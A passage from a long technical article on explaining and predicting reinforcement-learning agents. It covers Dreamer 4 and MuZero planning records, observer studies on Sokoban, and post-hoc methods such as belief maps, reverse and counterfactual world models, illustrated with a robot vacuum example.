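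The rollouts also come from earlier versions of the policy that finally acts. At the start of imagination training, the policy still behaves like the people in the recordings, and it changes with every update. If an early rollout shows the robot heading for the kitchen and running out of power, the final policy may have learned to avoid that mistake.

The log doesn't contain the comparison a search makes between possible actions. Earlier Dreamers started several rollouts from each recorded context, but Dreamer 4 starts only one, to get more variety and save memory. An engineer can see how one imagined action turned out, but not how the alternatives would have from the same point. The training program compares the rollout's return with the value head's estimate rather than with the returns of those alternatives.

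The rollouts affect the final action only through changes to the weights. If each change is small, their combined effect on one decision is roughly

ln π_final(a|s) ≈ ln π_start(a|s) + g₁·Δ₁ + g₂·Δ₂ + …

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Δ₁ is the first update's change to the weights, and g₁ measures how strongly each weight affected the logarithm of that probability at the time. The dot means multiplying the two for each weight and adding up the results.

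An engineer could use the saved weights from every update to estimate each term and list the practice that did most to make the robot dock. Some entries might be surprising, since an imagined trip to the kitchen can raise the probability of docking in the hallway. But each update averages over many rollouts, and the list could contain thousands of small effects that partly cancel out.

Training logs are more useful for explaining habits. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), a world model's errors can build up over imagined rollouts and bias the agent's decisions. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's model wrongly predicts that crossing carpet uses very little power. The log would contain many long, successful imagined trips across the bedroom carpet, which would explain why the real robot often gets stranded there.

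The engineer could test this explanation causally by correcting the model, repeating the training and checking whether the habit disappears. This takes far more work than repeating one search. It may also change the robot's behaviour in other rooms, which makes the result harder to interpret.

### Watching the agent practise

Dreamer 4's imagined rollouts are much easier to read than MuZero's, because the tokenizer can turn them back into video. Hafner and colleagues published frames from some of the training sequences, which show the agent breaking blocks, using tools and working at crafting tables. An inspector could watch these sequences with the predicted reward and value next to each frame. If the reward head predicted a reward for a new iron ingot while the furnace on the screen was empty, the inspector would have found a fault before anyone used the agent.

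People can also play inside the world model, which generates 21 frames per second on a single graphics processor. Hafner and colleagues tested it by having a person attempt 16 tasks, such as digging a pit and building a wall. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the best of the older models, a version of Oasis. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. An agent that practised in Oasis might learn that a few blocks are enough to make a wall, and anyone who watched its practice could see where the mistake came from.

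The video that Dreamer 4's world model generates can be readable and still be wrong. The model takes in only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change without reason. These errors matter because a player needs the right materials to craft anything. To keep the model from becoming too optimistic, the researchers trained its predictions only on the half of the training data that they had sampled evenly from the recordings. The other half consisted of sequences in which someone accomplished a task.

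The video also doesn't fully show what influenced the policy. The policy head receives the transformer's output, not the decoded picture, so it can respond to information that is hard to see in the video.

Researchers outside Google DeepMind can now study this kind of model. Noqta (2026) reports that OpenDreamer, an open reproduction of Dreamer 4 released in July 2026, includes the full pipeline for training the world model. Its browser demonstration lets visitors switch between real Minecraft and the model's version frame by frame.

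### Forecasts of the next eight steps

Fine-tuning also gives Dreamer 4 something that looks like a short plan. The policy and reward heads learn to predict actions and rewards up to eight steps ahead, with a separate output layer for each step. Right after fine-tuning, an engineer could therefore read a forecast of the next 0.4 seconds of play from the heads' outputs at a single moment.

The action forecasts probably become unreliable during imagination training, which trains the policy head only on the current action. Hafner and colleagues describe no step that keeps the predictions of later actions up to date. If training changes the parts of the head that all the output layers share, those predictions could change unpredictably. If the shared parts barely change, the predictions will still describe the old policy, which imitated people, and not the new policy that chooses the current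 action.

The reward forecasts remain, because imagination training does not change the reward head. However, the head was trained on recordings of people playing, so it predicts the rewards a person would get. The trained agent may act quite differently over the next eight steps.

Hafner and colleagues also describe no use for either forecast when the agent plays. Learning to make the forecasts helped shape the transformer, so it may have indirectly affected every action. But if the agent acts only on the output for the current step, an engineer could delete the other output layers before a game and the agent would play exactly the same moves. Saving the forecasts would still take few resources, and the engineer could check them against the agent's next few actions, but the forecasts would have no part in causing those actions.

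## Does seeing the plan help an observer predict the agent?

One way to test whether a saved plan is useful is to give it to an observer and see whether the observer predicts the agent better. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung and colleagues ran this test on agents that search before each move and agents that don't, all playing the same game. It is the most direct comparison of the two designs, and nobody seems to have published a replication. Their interest was practical, since someone may have time to stop a self-driving car if an observer can predict that it is about to run a red light.

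### Four agents and one observer

Chung and colleagues trained four agents on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban for 25 million steps. MuZero and Thinker plan with an explicit world model before every move. IMPALA is a reactive agent with no world model. DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM) also has no world model, but its recurrent network processes each board several times before the agent moves, and the agent behaves in some ways as if it were planning.

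The observer was a separate neural network that learned from examples of an agent's play. It received the current board and the move the agent was making, and it had one of two tasks. In action prediction, it predicted the agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. With four directions per move, there are 1,024 possible sequences. In event prediction, it predicted whether the agent would step on a marked blue tile within five steps.

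The researchers scored the tile predictions with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of "yes" answers that were right) and recall R (the share of real events the observer caught):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Accuracy would be misleading here. If an agent stepped on the tile in one case out of ten, an observer that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time, but its F1 score would be 0.

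Chung and colleagues then gave the observer some of the agent's internal computation as an extra input and measured how much its predictions improved.

| Agent | Extra input for the observer | Effect on predicting moves | Effect on predicting the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The most-visited rollout | Large improvement | Large improvement |
| Thinker | All rollouts | Large improvement | Large improvement |
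| DRC | Hidden activations of the recurrent network | Moderate improvement | None |
| IMPALA | Activations of the last convolutional layer | Moderate improvement at most | None |

The observer already knew the move that the search had just produced and had to predict the next five. This is a hard test for a plan, because MuZero and Thinker search again before each of those moves and can depart from the earlier plan. The experiment therefore measures how well the record of one decision predicts later decisions, not how well it explains the decision it records.

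### How much the plans helped

With 50,000 training examples, seeing the plan raised the observer's accuracy at predicting MuZero's moves from 40% to 87%. A prediction counted as correct only if every move in the sequence was right, so the accuracy for single moves must have been higher. If mistakes were equally likely at every move and independent of each other, single-move accuracy would be about 83% without the plan and about 97% with it.

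With MuZero, the observer reached 87% using only the most-visited rollout, a small part of the decision record that contains no rejected options. The experiment did not measure how useful the rejected options and their scores would be for answering other questions, such as how close the decision was.

The activations of DRC and IMPALA helped much less. Chung and colleagues call IMPALA's gain "minimal" in their conference slides but moderate in the paper. They suggest that the activations didn't help with the tile because it was probably irrelevant to the agents, so their networks didn't need to represent it.

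A value-equivalent world model, trained only to predict rewards and values, would not need to represent the tile either. Chung and colleagues added a training loss so that the world model's predictions would also show features that don't affect the reward. An observer with an ordinary MuZero could still trace the planned moves across the current board and see whether they crossed the tile. But a plan from a value-equivalent model might be of little use for predicting events that don't follow so simply from the moves.

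### Whether the observer missed a plan inside DRC

Later research suggests that DRC's activations contain more information than the observer extracted. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a DRC agent. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts one property from a network's activations. Their best probe predicted the directions of future box moves and was right more than 90% of the time for moves up to 50 steps ahead. They left the first five steps of each game, when the plan was still forming, out of its training and test data.

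*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors, Chung and Krueger, with the prediction study, offers a reason an observer could miss this information. The researchers trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from all the activations in a layer. These did only slightly better than probes given only the board. Much smaller probes, each given the activations for a single square, could predict whether the agent would enter that square again and from which direction. DRC's plan is more like a map marked with arrows than a list of moves, and it may include several possible paths at once.

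The observer in the prediction study was a deep network, so in principle it could have learned to follow the arrows, but it had few examples to learn from. It had 50,000, each with a single answer for the whole board. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on about 106,600 boards with a label for each of 64 squares, or almost seven million labels. Labels from the same board are partly redundant, but the difference is still very large.

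The same explanation could apply to the tile. Bush and colleagues' probes could read whether the agent would step on a given square later in the game. Chung's observer needed to know whether the agent would do so within five steps, which a map without times doesn't directly show.

DRC may also have had too little training to finish learning to plan. The prediction study trained it for 25 million steps, while the agent that Bush and colleagues studied trained for 250 million. That agent's internal plan formed mostly early in training, but probes read it somewhat less well after 50 million steps than at the end. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of their agent's benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps.

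The result for MuZero still holds, but the gap between plans and activations depends partly on how much effort an observer puts into decoding the activations. An engineer can read a rollout without any training examples because it is already a list of moves.

### Simulating the agent instead

Someone who has a copy of a reactive agent can predict its behavior without reading its internal computation, by running the copy in a simulated world and watching what it does. For the vacuum cleaner, this would mean loading its policy into a simulation of the house, starting it in the hallway with 30% battery and seeing where it goes.

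Chung and colleagues also tested DRC and IMPALA, which leave no plan behind. They trained a world model of Sokoban, ran each agent in it from the current board, and gave the resulting rollouts to the observer. When the world model was accurate, the observer predicted these two agents better than it had predicted MuZero and Thinker from their plans.

The result makes sense because, in a perfect world model, the copy receives exactly the observations the real agent will receive and applies the same policy to them. Its rollouts therefore follow the same probabilities as the real agent's behaviour, and the only uncertainty comes from random draws. MuZero's plan is a less direct guide because fewer simulations support its later moves than its first, and a new search may change those later moves.

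Sokoban is nearly ideal for simulation because the whole board is visible and each move has one definite result. Chung and colleagues also never simulated MuZero or Thinker, so their comparison varies both the prediction method and the agent. An engineer could in principle simulate a planner, but it would take more computation. Thinker takes 19 imaginary steps per move, so predicting five moves would take about 100 steps of a world model, compared with five for a reactive agent. If simulation worked equally well for planners, an observer with an accurate world model would have little need for their plans to predict their moves.

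A simulated rollout also provides different evidence from a decision record. It can show that the vacuum cleaner will probably dock, but it doesn't include scores or compare docking with the bedroom option.

### When the world model is worse

Chung and colleagues conjectured that plans would be the better guide unless the world model closely matched the real environment. They tested this by weakening the model or making its task harder. In one test they used a smaller world model, in another they added random no-ops (steps on which the player stays put) to the game, and in the last they hid the player's position.

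Predictions of moves generally stayed more accurate when based on plans than when based on simulation. Results for the tile were mixed. Each test used only one trained agent per algorithm, so some of the differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

Their explanation is that a planner learns to act with an imperfect model, while a reactive agent has never had to cope with a model's mistakes. Suppose a world model wrongly places a chair in the bedroom doorway. A vacuum cleaner that plans with this model will choose another room and head there. As with the unplugged dock, its plan predicts its behaviour even though the model is wrong. If an engineer simulates a reactive vacuum cleaner in the same model, the simulated one will turn away from the imaginary chair, while the real one will drive into the bedroom.

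This protection is limited, since the planner may detect the open doorway on the way and change its plan. It also protects predictions about moves more than predictions about where they lead. If the model has the player's position wrong, a plan could contain the right five moves and still predict that the player ends up on the wrong side of the tile. This may partly explain the mixed results.

Random no-ops make any prediction harder. If one move in ten failed, five moves in a row would all succeed only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). After a failure, the agent would usually have to repeat the move, which would delay every later move by one step. No record of the agent's reasoning could show in advance which moves will fail.

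### Simulated robots

Outside Sokoban, researchers have tested the simulation approach mostly on robots, using learned models that generate video of what a robot's cameras would see. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested eight versions of a robot policy in a model based on the video generator Veo. The policy chose movements based on the generated images, and the model then generated the next images. People watched each eight-second video and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

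The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 trials with real two-armed robots. The simulation ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. It also predicted that extra objects on the table would hurt the best policy least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The videos also gave some idea of how the policy failed. In one, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana, which was more familiar from its training.

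World models did worse on a harder test. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them with RoboTwin, a conventional robot simulator, using five policies. It sorted failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. The models' estimates of how often each kind of failure happened were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. Rerunning the same policies in RoboTwin changed the failure rates there by only 6.1 points, so chance accounts for little of the error.

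The models also tended to underestimate the effects of small changes. Zhang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy succeeded much less often in one scene than in the other, and ran each pair in all seven models. In 95.2% of these comparisons, the model predicted too small a difference. In one pair, a policy that always succeeded with a bottle turned to −60° always failed when the bottle was at −80°. Four models predicted that it would do better at −80°, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

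These robot studies test an easier kind of prediction than Chung and colleagues did, because they compare success and failure rates over many attempts. A simulation could give a correct failure rate of 50% while failing in exactly the attempts where the real robot succeeds. Even so, the models in *WorldFailBench* often got the rates wrong. Simulation's advantage over plans in Sokoban therefore probably depends on a better world model than robots have so far. Neither robot study includes an agent that saves its plans, so how well plans would predict a robot under the same conditions is still an open question.

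### Prediction and understanding

Chung and colleagues' observer was a network trained on thousands of examples, so it could use a plan in ways that a person reading it could not. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner always did the opposite of the third step in its saved plan. The network would soon learn to reverse that step and would predict the robot perfectly, while a person who read the plan as written would be wrong every time. High accuracy therefore shows that a plan contains information about the agent's later moves, but not that a person can read it.

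Other researchers have used people as observers. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's run and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. They did significantly better with explanations from the method under test than with simpler explanations or none. Their odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high, depending on the comparison. A language model generated these explanations, and they were not plans the agent had used, so an explanation can improve people's predictions without being a record of the decision.

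Correctly predicting an action from a record also doesn't show that the record caused the action. Suppose the vacuum cleaner docks because of its safety rule, but its saved table also ranks docking first. An observer who relies on the table will correctly predict that the vacuum cleaner docks but will be wrong about why.

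## Can the missing record be rebuilt afterwards?

Suppose a reactive robot vacuum docks at 30% battery when its owner wanted the bedroom cleaned, and the manufacturer has to explain why. The robot never compared its options, so there is no saved comparison to consult. The engineers still have the trained policy and perhaps some stored values or the world model from training.

Post-hoc reconstruction means working out afterwards what an agent expected, if it stored no record when it acted. Engineers can often forecast what would have followed each action. Finding out what the agent expected is harder, and showing that this expectation produced the action is harder still.

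### Two futures with the same value

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, proved that one can't tell from a value estimate alone which future it refers to. In their example, an agent moves up or down for no reward, then moves up or down again and collects a reward.

| First move | Second move | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 2 |
| Up | Down | 1 |
| Down | Up | 1 |
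| Down | Down | 2 |

A fully trained agent gives the starting state a value of 2, whether it will move up twice or down twice. An investigator who sees only this value can't tell which route the agent expected to take. Yau and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, nobody can reliably infer an agent's plans from how earlier agents with similar values behaved.

They conclude that no post-hoc method can produce this kind of explanation, but they proved something narrower. Their theorem covers tasks with several equally good policies, and they consider only one value at a time in the argument. An engineer with the full table of values for this chain, who also knew where each move leads, could infer more. From the upper state, moving up is worth 2 and moving down is worth 1, so an agent that has gone up will go up again. The table leaves only the tie at the start unresolved, and the agent's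 first move resolves it.

The problem also extends beyond the theorem. Even without ties, a value of 2 could mean either a guaranteed reward of 2 or a 50% chance of 4 and otherwise nothing.

The proof also doesn't cover information stored outside the values. A network's activations may contain clues about later moves, and engineers can rerun a world model if they kept it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can give a sufficiently capable agent many different goals can use its policy's choices alone to work out how its environment behaves.

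Suppose an engineer wants to know how often the kitchen door is open. She lets the robot choose between two goals. It can turn left and then find the door open at most 30 times in 100 tries, or turn right and then find it open more than 30 times. A capable robot picks the goal that is more likely to succeed, so its first turn shows which outcome is more likely. She repeats the test with other thresholds until the robot switches direction, which happens near the true frequency.

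If P is the true probability of an outcome, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the length of the longest sequence of subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments the agent can't fully observe, though randomness makes the estimate less accurate.

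This method recovers facts about the environment, not what the agent expected from one decision. Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. The method also needs an agent that accepts new goals, so it wouldn't work on a vacuum cleaner with one fixed reward. They also proved that no procedure can recover even part of a model from agents that pursue only immediate results.

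### Learning a belief map alongside the values

Yau and colleagues' own remedy has to start during training. Next to each value, the agent learns a belief map, which holds the number of times it expects to visit every state and take every action there, with later visits counting for less. Whenever the agent updates a value, it also updates the map H:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

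The term 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest value in the next state. This is the same rule that updated the vacuum cleaner's values on the dock, with a visit in place of the reward. The belief map blends the same experiences as the stored value, with the same weights, but keeps a separate total for each state and action.

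In the decision chain, the finished map for moving up has a 1 for "start, up" and a 1 for "upper state, up". The map for moving down has its 1s on the lower route, so the two futures that shared a value are now easy to tell apart. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2 in both cases. In general, with R(x) as the reward for a state and action x,

Q(s, a) = sum over all x of H(s, a)[x] · R(x)

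If the agent uses tables and both tables start at zero, this equation holds after every update, because its two sides start equal and each update changes them by the same amount.

Yau and colleagues tried the method on a simplified game of blackjack. For a hand of 10 against the dealer's 7, the map for taking another card showed that the agent expected to keep drawing until it had a high total. The map peaked at 20 because many cards are worth ten.

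They also compared two agents that each held 7 against the dealer's 5, one well trained and the other trained on a small, fixed set of stored experience. The second agent's map overstated the chance of going bust after drawing a card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. Simulating its play would not have revealed this overestimate, because a simulation deals cards at the real odds.

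The belief map therefore recovers an agent's mistaken expectation, which a forecast can miss. With tables, the map is an exact breakdown of the values the agent uses to choose its actions. The map itself doesn't cause those actions, and the agent would play the same way if it were deleted.

The breakdown takes a lot of memory. Taxi, a standard test in which an agent drives a passenger across a small grid, has 500 states and 6 actions, so the agent needs 3,000 values. A full set of belief maps would contain 3,000 × 3,000, or 9 million, numbers. Yau and colleagues say the method works best on small problems that are easy to draw.

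Larger problems need neural networks, for which the guarantee no longer holds. Networks start from random weights, so the map and the values are inconsistent from the first step, and training may never make them fully consistent. Yau and colleagues still got informative maps from networks, but they warn that a wrong map could lead investigators to blame the wrong party after an accident.

### Forecasting what a finished policy will do

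If nobody kept a belief map, engineers can train a separate forecaster for the finished policy. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, built one that also predicts when things will happen, which a belief map doesn't show. They split a value into its expected outcomes at each future step:

Q(s, a) = O₀(s, a) + γO₁(s, a) + γ²O₂(s, a) + …

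Each O is the expected outcome a given number of steps after the agent takes action a and then follows its policy. The outcome can be a reward or the probability of an event, such as refuelling. The forecaster learns the running total up to each step, and subtracting one total from the next gives the outcome at a single step. If it predicts 0.1 refuelling stops within four steps and 0.7 within five, the predicted chance of refuelling at the fifth step is 60%.

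Ruggeri and colleagues tested this on a version of Taxi with limited fuel and a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic at each move. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed the taxi picking up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and most likely finishing the trip at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and reaching the passenger no earlier than about step 18. A reader comparing the two forecasts can see the fuel level at which the policy changes strategy.

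The forecaster also covers actions the policy rejects, so an engineer can compare them with the chosen one, but those forecasts are less dependable. Ruggeri and colleagues checked the predictions against exact answers computed from the game's rules. The average errors were very small, but the largest errors in an event's probability were 12 to 28 percentage points for the chosen actions and 21 to 78 for the rejected ones. The researchers call the explanations reliable, which is fair on average, but an investigator usually cares about one unusual decision, where the error could be much larger.

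The forecaster learns from how the environment responds, so it predicts what will happen, not what the agent expected. If engineers trained one for the overcautious blackjack agent, it would give roughly the true odds of going bust. A more accurate forecaster would reveal even less of the mistaken expectation behind the agent's play.

### Running a world model backwards

Agents in the Dreamer family train inside a world model that engineers can keep. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) used one of these agents, DreamerV3, to show people what the agent would have had to observe to act differently.

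They added a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from an action and the state that followed it. It learns from the same experience as the ordinary model, in reverse order. A person names the action the agent should have taken. The ordinary model predicts where that action would have led, and the reverse model uses that prediction to produce a state in which the agent might have taken it. The owner of the vacuum cleaner could name "clean the bedroom" and get a picture of the hallway with the bedroom door open. If the door was closed that afternoon, that may be why the vacuum cleaner didn't clean the bedroom.

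Singh and colleagues tested these images on 70 people. The participants watched agents fail to make coffee in a simple video game with made-up recipes. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the agent's attempt, and 37 people also saw a generated image next to each snapshot. All the participants then named the cause of the failure by picking one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

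| Change to the kitchen | Correct with images | Correct without images |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

This is a large improvement, and the people who saw the images took no longer to answer. Most explanation methods have weaker evidence. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 238 papers on explaining such agents, only 55 of which had tested their method on users.

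However, Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted their agents, training each one in a single fixed kitchen so that it would struggle with any change. The generated images were therefore probably close to pictures of that kitchen, and participants could find the problem by comparing two pictures. A screenshot of the original kitchen might have helped just as much, but no group received one.

When a robot has been trained in thousands of homes, many different scenes could have come before the same result, and the reverse model might generate one that has little to do with the robot's choice. The model's training also never checks whether the policy would take the preferred action in the generated scene. Engineers could check this by giving the image to the policy as input. If the vacuum cleaner still docks when it sees an open bedroom door, the closed door was not the reason it docked.

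### World models that show cause and effect

Most learned world models connect every input to every output, so they may predict that the battery will run down without showing which part of the situation drains it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) trained a model with far fewer connections. It keeps a connection from one variable to another only if a statistical test finds that the first still helps to predict the second when all the other inputs are known.

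To explain an action, the program simulates what the agent will probably do next and traces the connections from the action to later rewards. In a small task from the strategy game StarCraft II, the agent had to produce as many marines (soldiers) as possible within 15 minutes. These connections explained why the agent built supply depots, which don't produce marines themselves. Depots allow the player to build barracks, which produce marines, and raise the limit on how many marines the player can have.

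The model did not link the number of workers to the amount of money, although more workers earn more money in the real game. Yu and colleagues concluded that the agent had not explored building workers enough to discover this. The agent practised inside the same model, where extra workers brought no extra income, so an engineer who noticed the missing link would have found a likely cause of a weakness in the policy.

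In another test, Yu and colleagues fitted a model to 150,000 samples from an agent that had already learned to land a spacecraft. The model included no cause for the craft coming to rest, so they inferred that coming to rest was not an important consideration for the policy. This inference is weaker because the samples may have contained too few examples of the craft coming to rest, and because the agent had never learned from the model.

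The method recovered 99.3% of the true connections in an environment built to test it. But it needs named variables, and Yu and colleagues had to reduce hundreds of measurements from StarCraft II to six before using it. Engineers couldn't do the same with a latent state unless they first found out what its numbers represent.

### What the other action would have done that day

After an accident, people often ask whether another action would have turned out better in the same circumstances. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a world model trained only on what happened isn't enough by itself to answer this, however accurate it is. Each past event shows the result of only one action under those exact conditions.

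Suppose the vacuum cleaner cleans either the kitchen or the bedroom each day, and hidden conditions make some days better than others. A good day for the bedroom might also be a good day for the kitchen, or it might be a bad one. If the robot picks its room at random, its records could look exactly the same in both cases. Even with a perfect model of those records, the engineer couldn't work out how the kitchen would have gone on a day when the robot did well in the bedroom.

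*Counterfactual World Models* offers a partial solution, which uses the real result to correct the prediction:

result of the other action ≈ real result + prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken

Suppose the robot starts at 30% battery, and its model predicts 18% left after the bedroom and 8% after the kitchen. It cleans the bedroom and has 12% left. The formula gives 12 + 8 − 18 = 2% for the kitchen, so the robot would have finished it with almost no charge.

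This is right if something drained a fixed 6 points that day, such as a light left on. If the battery was worn and everything used 50% more power than expected, the kitchen would have needed 33 points and the robot would have been stranded. The formula works best over short periods, when the action and the hidden disturbance affect the system separately. It can fail when the disturbance grows with the action, as with the worn battery, or when objects collide.

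The correction is very effective where its assumptions roughly hold. In four simulated environments, the model explained 38–46% of the variation in the true alternative results before the correction and 86–96% after it, without retraining.

Companies already use world models to replay past events with different actions. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) cites Waymo, which took a recorded drive and simulated it along a different route. Such a replay can show what might have happened, but the proof implies that showing what would have happened that day requires further assumptions. A saved search has the same limit, because its predictions for the rejected options date from before the event and can't account for hidden conditions that only the result revealed.

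### The difference between a forecast and a reason

A correct prediction of an action's consequences doesn't explain why the policy chose that action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car at a junction. A sign gives the direction and distance to the car's destination, and the car follows the direction and turns right. Turning left would have led there by a route of the same length. A correct forecast of the distance would be the same for both turns, so it can't explain why the car turned right.

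Two cars can also make the same turn for different reasons. Suppose one uses only the direction on the sign, while the other can work out the turn from either the direction or the distance. Both always turn right when they can read the whole sign. To tell them apart, Beechey and colleagues hide parts of the sign and measure how the probability of turning right changes. They then average the effect of each part over every order in which the car could learn them. This average is called the part's Shapley value. With nothing visible, each car turns right half the time. The direction accounts for the whole increase from 50% to 100% for the first car, while the direction and the distance account for 25 points each for the second.

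The same gap appears when an engineer runs a saved world model after the vacuum cleaner has docked. The model may rank docking first, but the policy did not use the model when it chose to dock, so the model's forecast did not cause that decision.

To find the reason for the decision, the engineer has to change the policy's inputs, such as the battery reading, and see whether the action changes. If the robot docks at 30% but cleans the bedroom at 40%, the low battery was part of the reason.

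Designers can also make forecasts part of the choice. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) built an agent that predicts human-defined features of the future and computes each action's value from those predictions. For the vacuum cleaner, the features might be the area cleaned and the chance of getting stranded. Changing a prediction can change the action, so the predictions can pass the causal test without a search. But designers have to choose the features before training, so the method can't help explain a robot already built without them.

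## When does a search record mislead?

A saved search contains the comparison the agent made, so an investigator doesn't have to guess at it, but the record can still give a false picture of the decision. People may be unable to interpret the simulated states, and the predictions may be wrong. The search may also have skipped the option that mattered, or a score may come mostly from one number that nobody can break down.

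### Why MuZero's states need not depict anything

MuZero's model belongs to the value-equivalent family, which only has to get rewards and values right. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, state the condition exactly. For a chosen set of policies, the model must satisfy

ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every policy π in the set and every state s

Let v_π(s) be the average total reward that policy π earns from state s in the real environment, and ṽ_π(s) the same quantity in the model. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the two are equal for every policy that picks one definite action in each state, the best policy in the model is also a best policy in reality.

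The condition doesn't require a model to predict what the states look like. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's observations include the colour of the hallway lights, which affects neither the dirt nor the battery. A model could wrongly predict that the lights turn green whenever the robot moves and still meet the condition. A stricter version of value equivalence requires correct results after every step for every possible function of the state, so only a perfect model would meet it. Grimm and colleagues argue for the looser version because an agent with limited capacity shouldn't use that capacity to model irrelevant details such as the lights.

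They also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training pushes its model towards the looser condition. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that a latent state need not match the true state of the game, or even contain enough information to redraw the screen. MuZero's saved states therefore fail the readability test by design, and better training of the same kind wouldn't make them pass.

This training also doesn't guarantee correct values. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that losses like MuZero's, as researchers normally use them, can reach their minimum without producing the correct model and value estimates. They propose corrections, but a reader of an existing MuZero record can't assume that its values are right just because the model's states didn't have to match the environment's.

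### Turning latent states into pictures

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small MuZero agents on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Some agents used latent states of only four numbers, which the researchers projected into three dimensions and plotted. The plot preserved much of the layout of the car's real positions and speeds, although the training did not require this. It also placed states with similar values close together.

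They then plotted one successful run in two ways. For the first line, they encoded every real observation from the run. For the second, they encoded only the starting observation and let the model predict the rest from the same actions. The lines should have coincided, but the second ran through a completely different region. So an engineer who had learned what encoded observations look like couldn't use that knowledge to read a search tree, where every state except the root is predicted.

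A decoder gets around this problem by learning to turn latent states, including predicted ones, back into images, but those images can leave out something the agent uses. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder on Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. The decoded board positions were clear for the first few predicted moves but blurry by about the twentieth. The Atari images were worse, and in Breakout the ball was missing. The agent still averaged 359 points in Breakout, which it could hardly have done without tracking the ball, so the latent state probably contained the ball's position even though the decoder didn't draw it.

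Guei and colleagues also decoded a search tree from Gomoku, in which a player wins by getting five stones in a row. Legal positions were decoded accurately, but impossible ones, such as a position with a stone played on an occupied point, were blurry. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the value estimate still favoured Black. The researchers found that values stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond the end of a game. A branch like this would correctly show who wins even though its moves could not happen in a real game.

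Adding a decoder doesn't seem to weaken play much. Guei and colleagues' agents played slightly better with one in both board games, while the Atari results were mixed. Hamrick and colleagues found that training MuZero to reconstruct its observations made its model more faithful and left its performance about the same. De Vries and colleagues tried a different loss, which penalises the distance between a predicted state and the encoding of the real observation. This loss brought the two lines closer together and sped up learning on Mountain Car, but it didn't help on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

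Representations can also be readable in forms other than pictures. *Model-based Planning for Efficient Task Execution* (Ding, 2025) describes a navigation planner built on a model trained with both images and language, so that people can decode the representations it plans with.

### The model is weakest on the options the agent rejects

A reader who can see what the model predicted still needs to know whether to believe it. He and colleagues measured this for MuZero with 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout. For a sequence of actions, they compared the rewards the model predicted, u, with the rewards the real environment gave, r:

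error = |(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − (u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …)|

When the actions came from the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero over a few steps and grew steadily as the sequences got longer. The longest sequences had ten steps, or five in Breakout.

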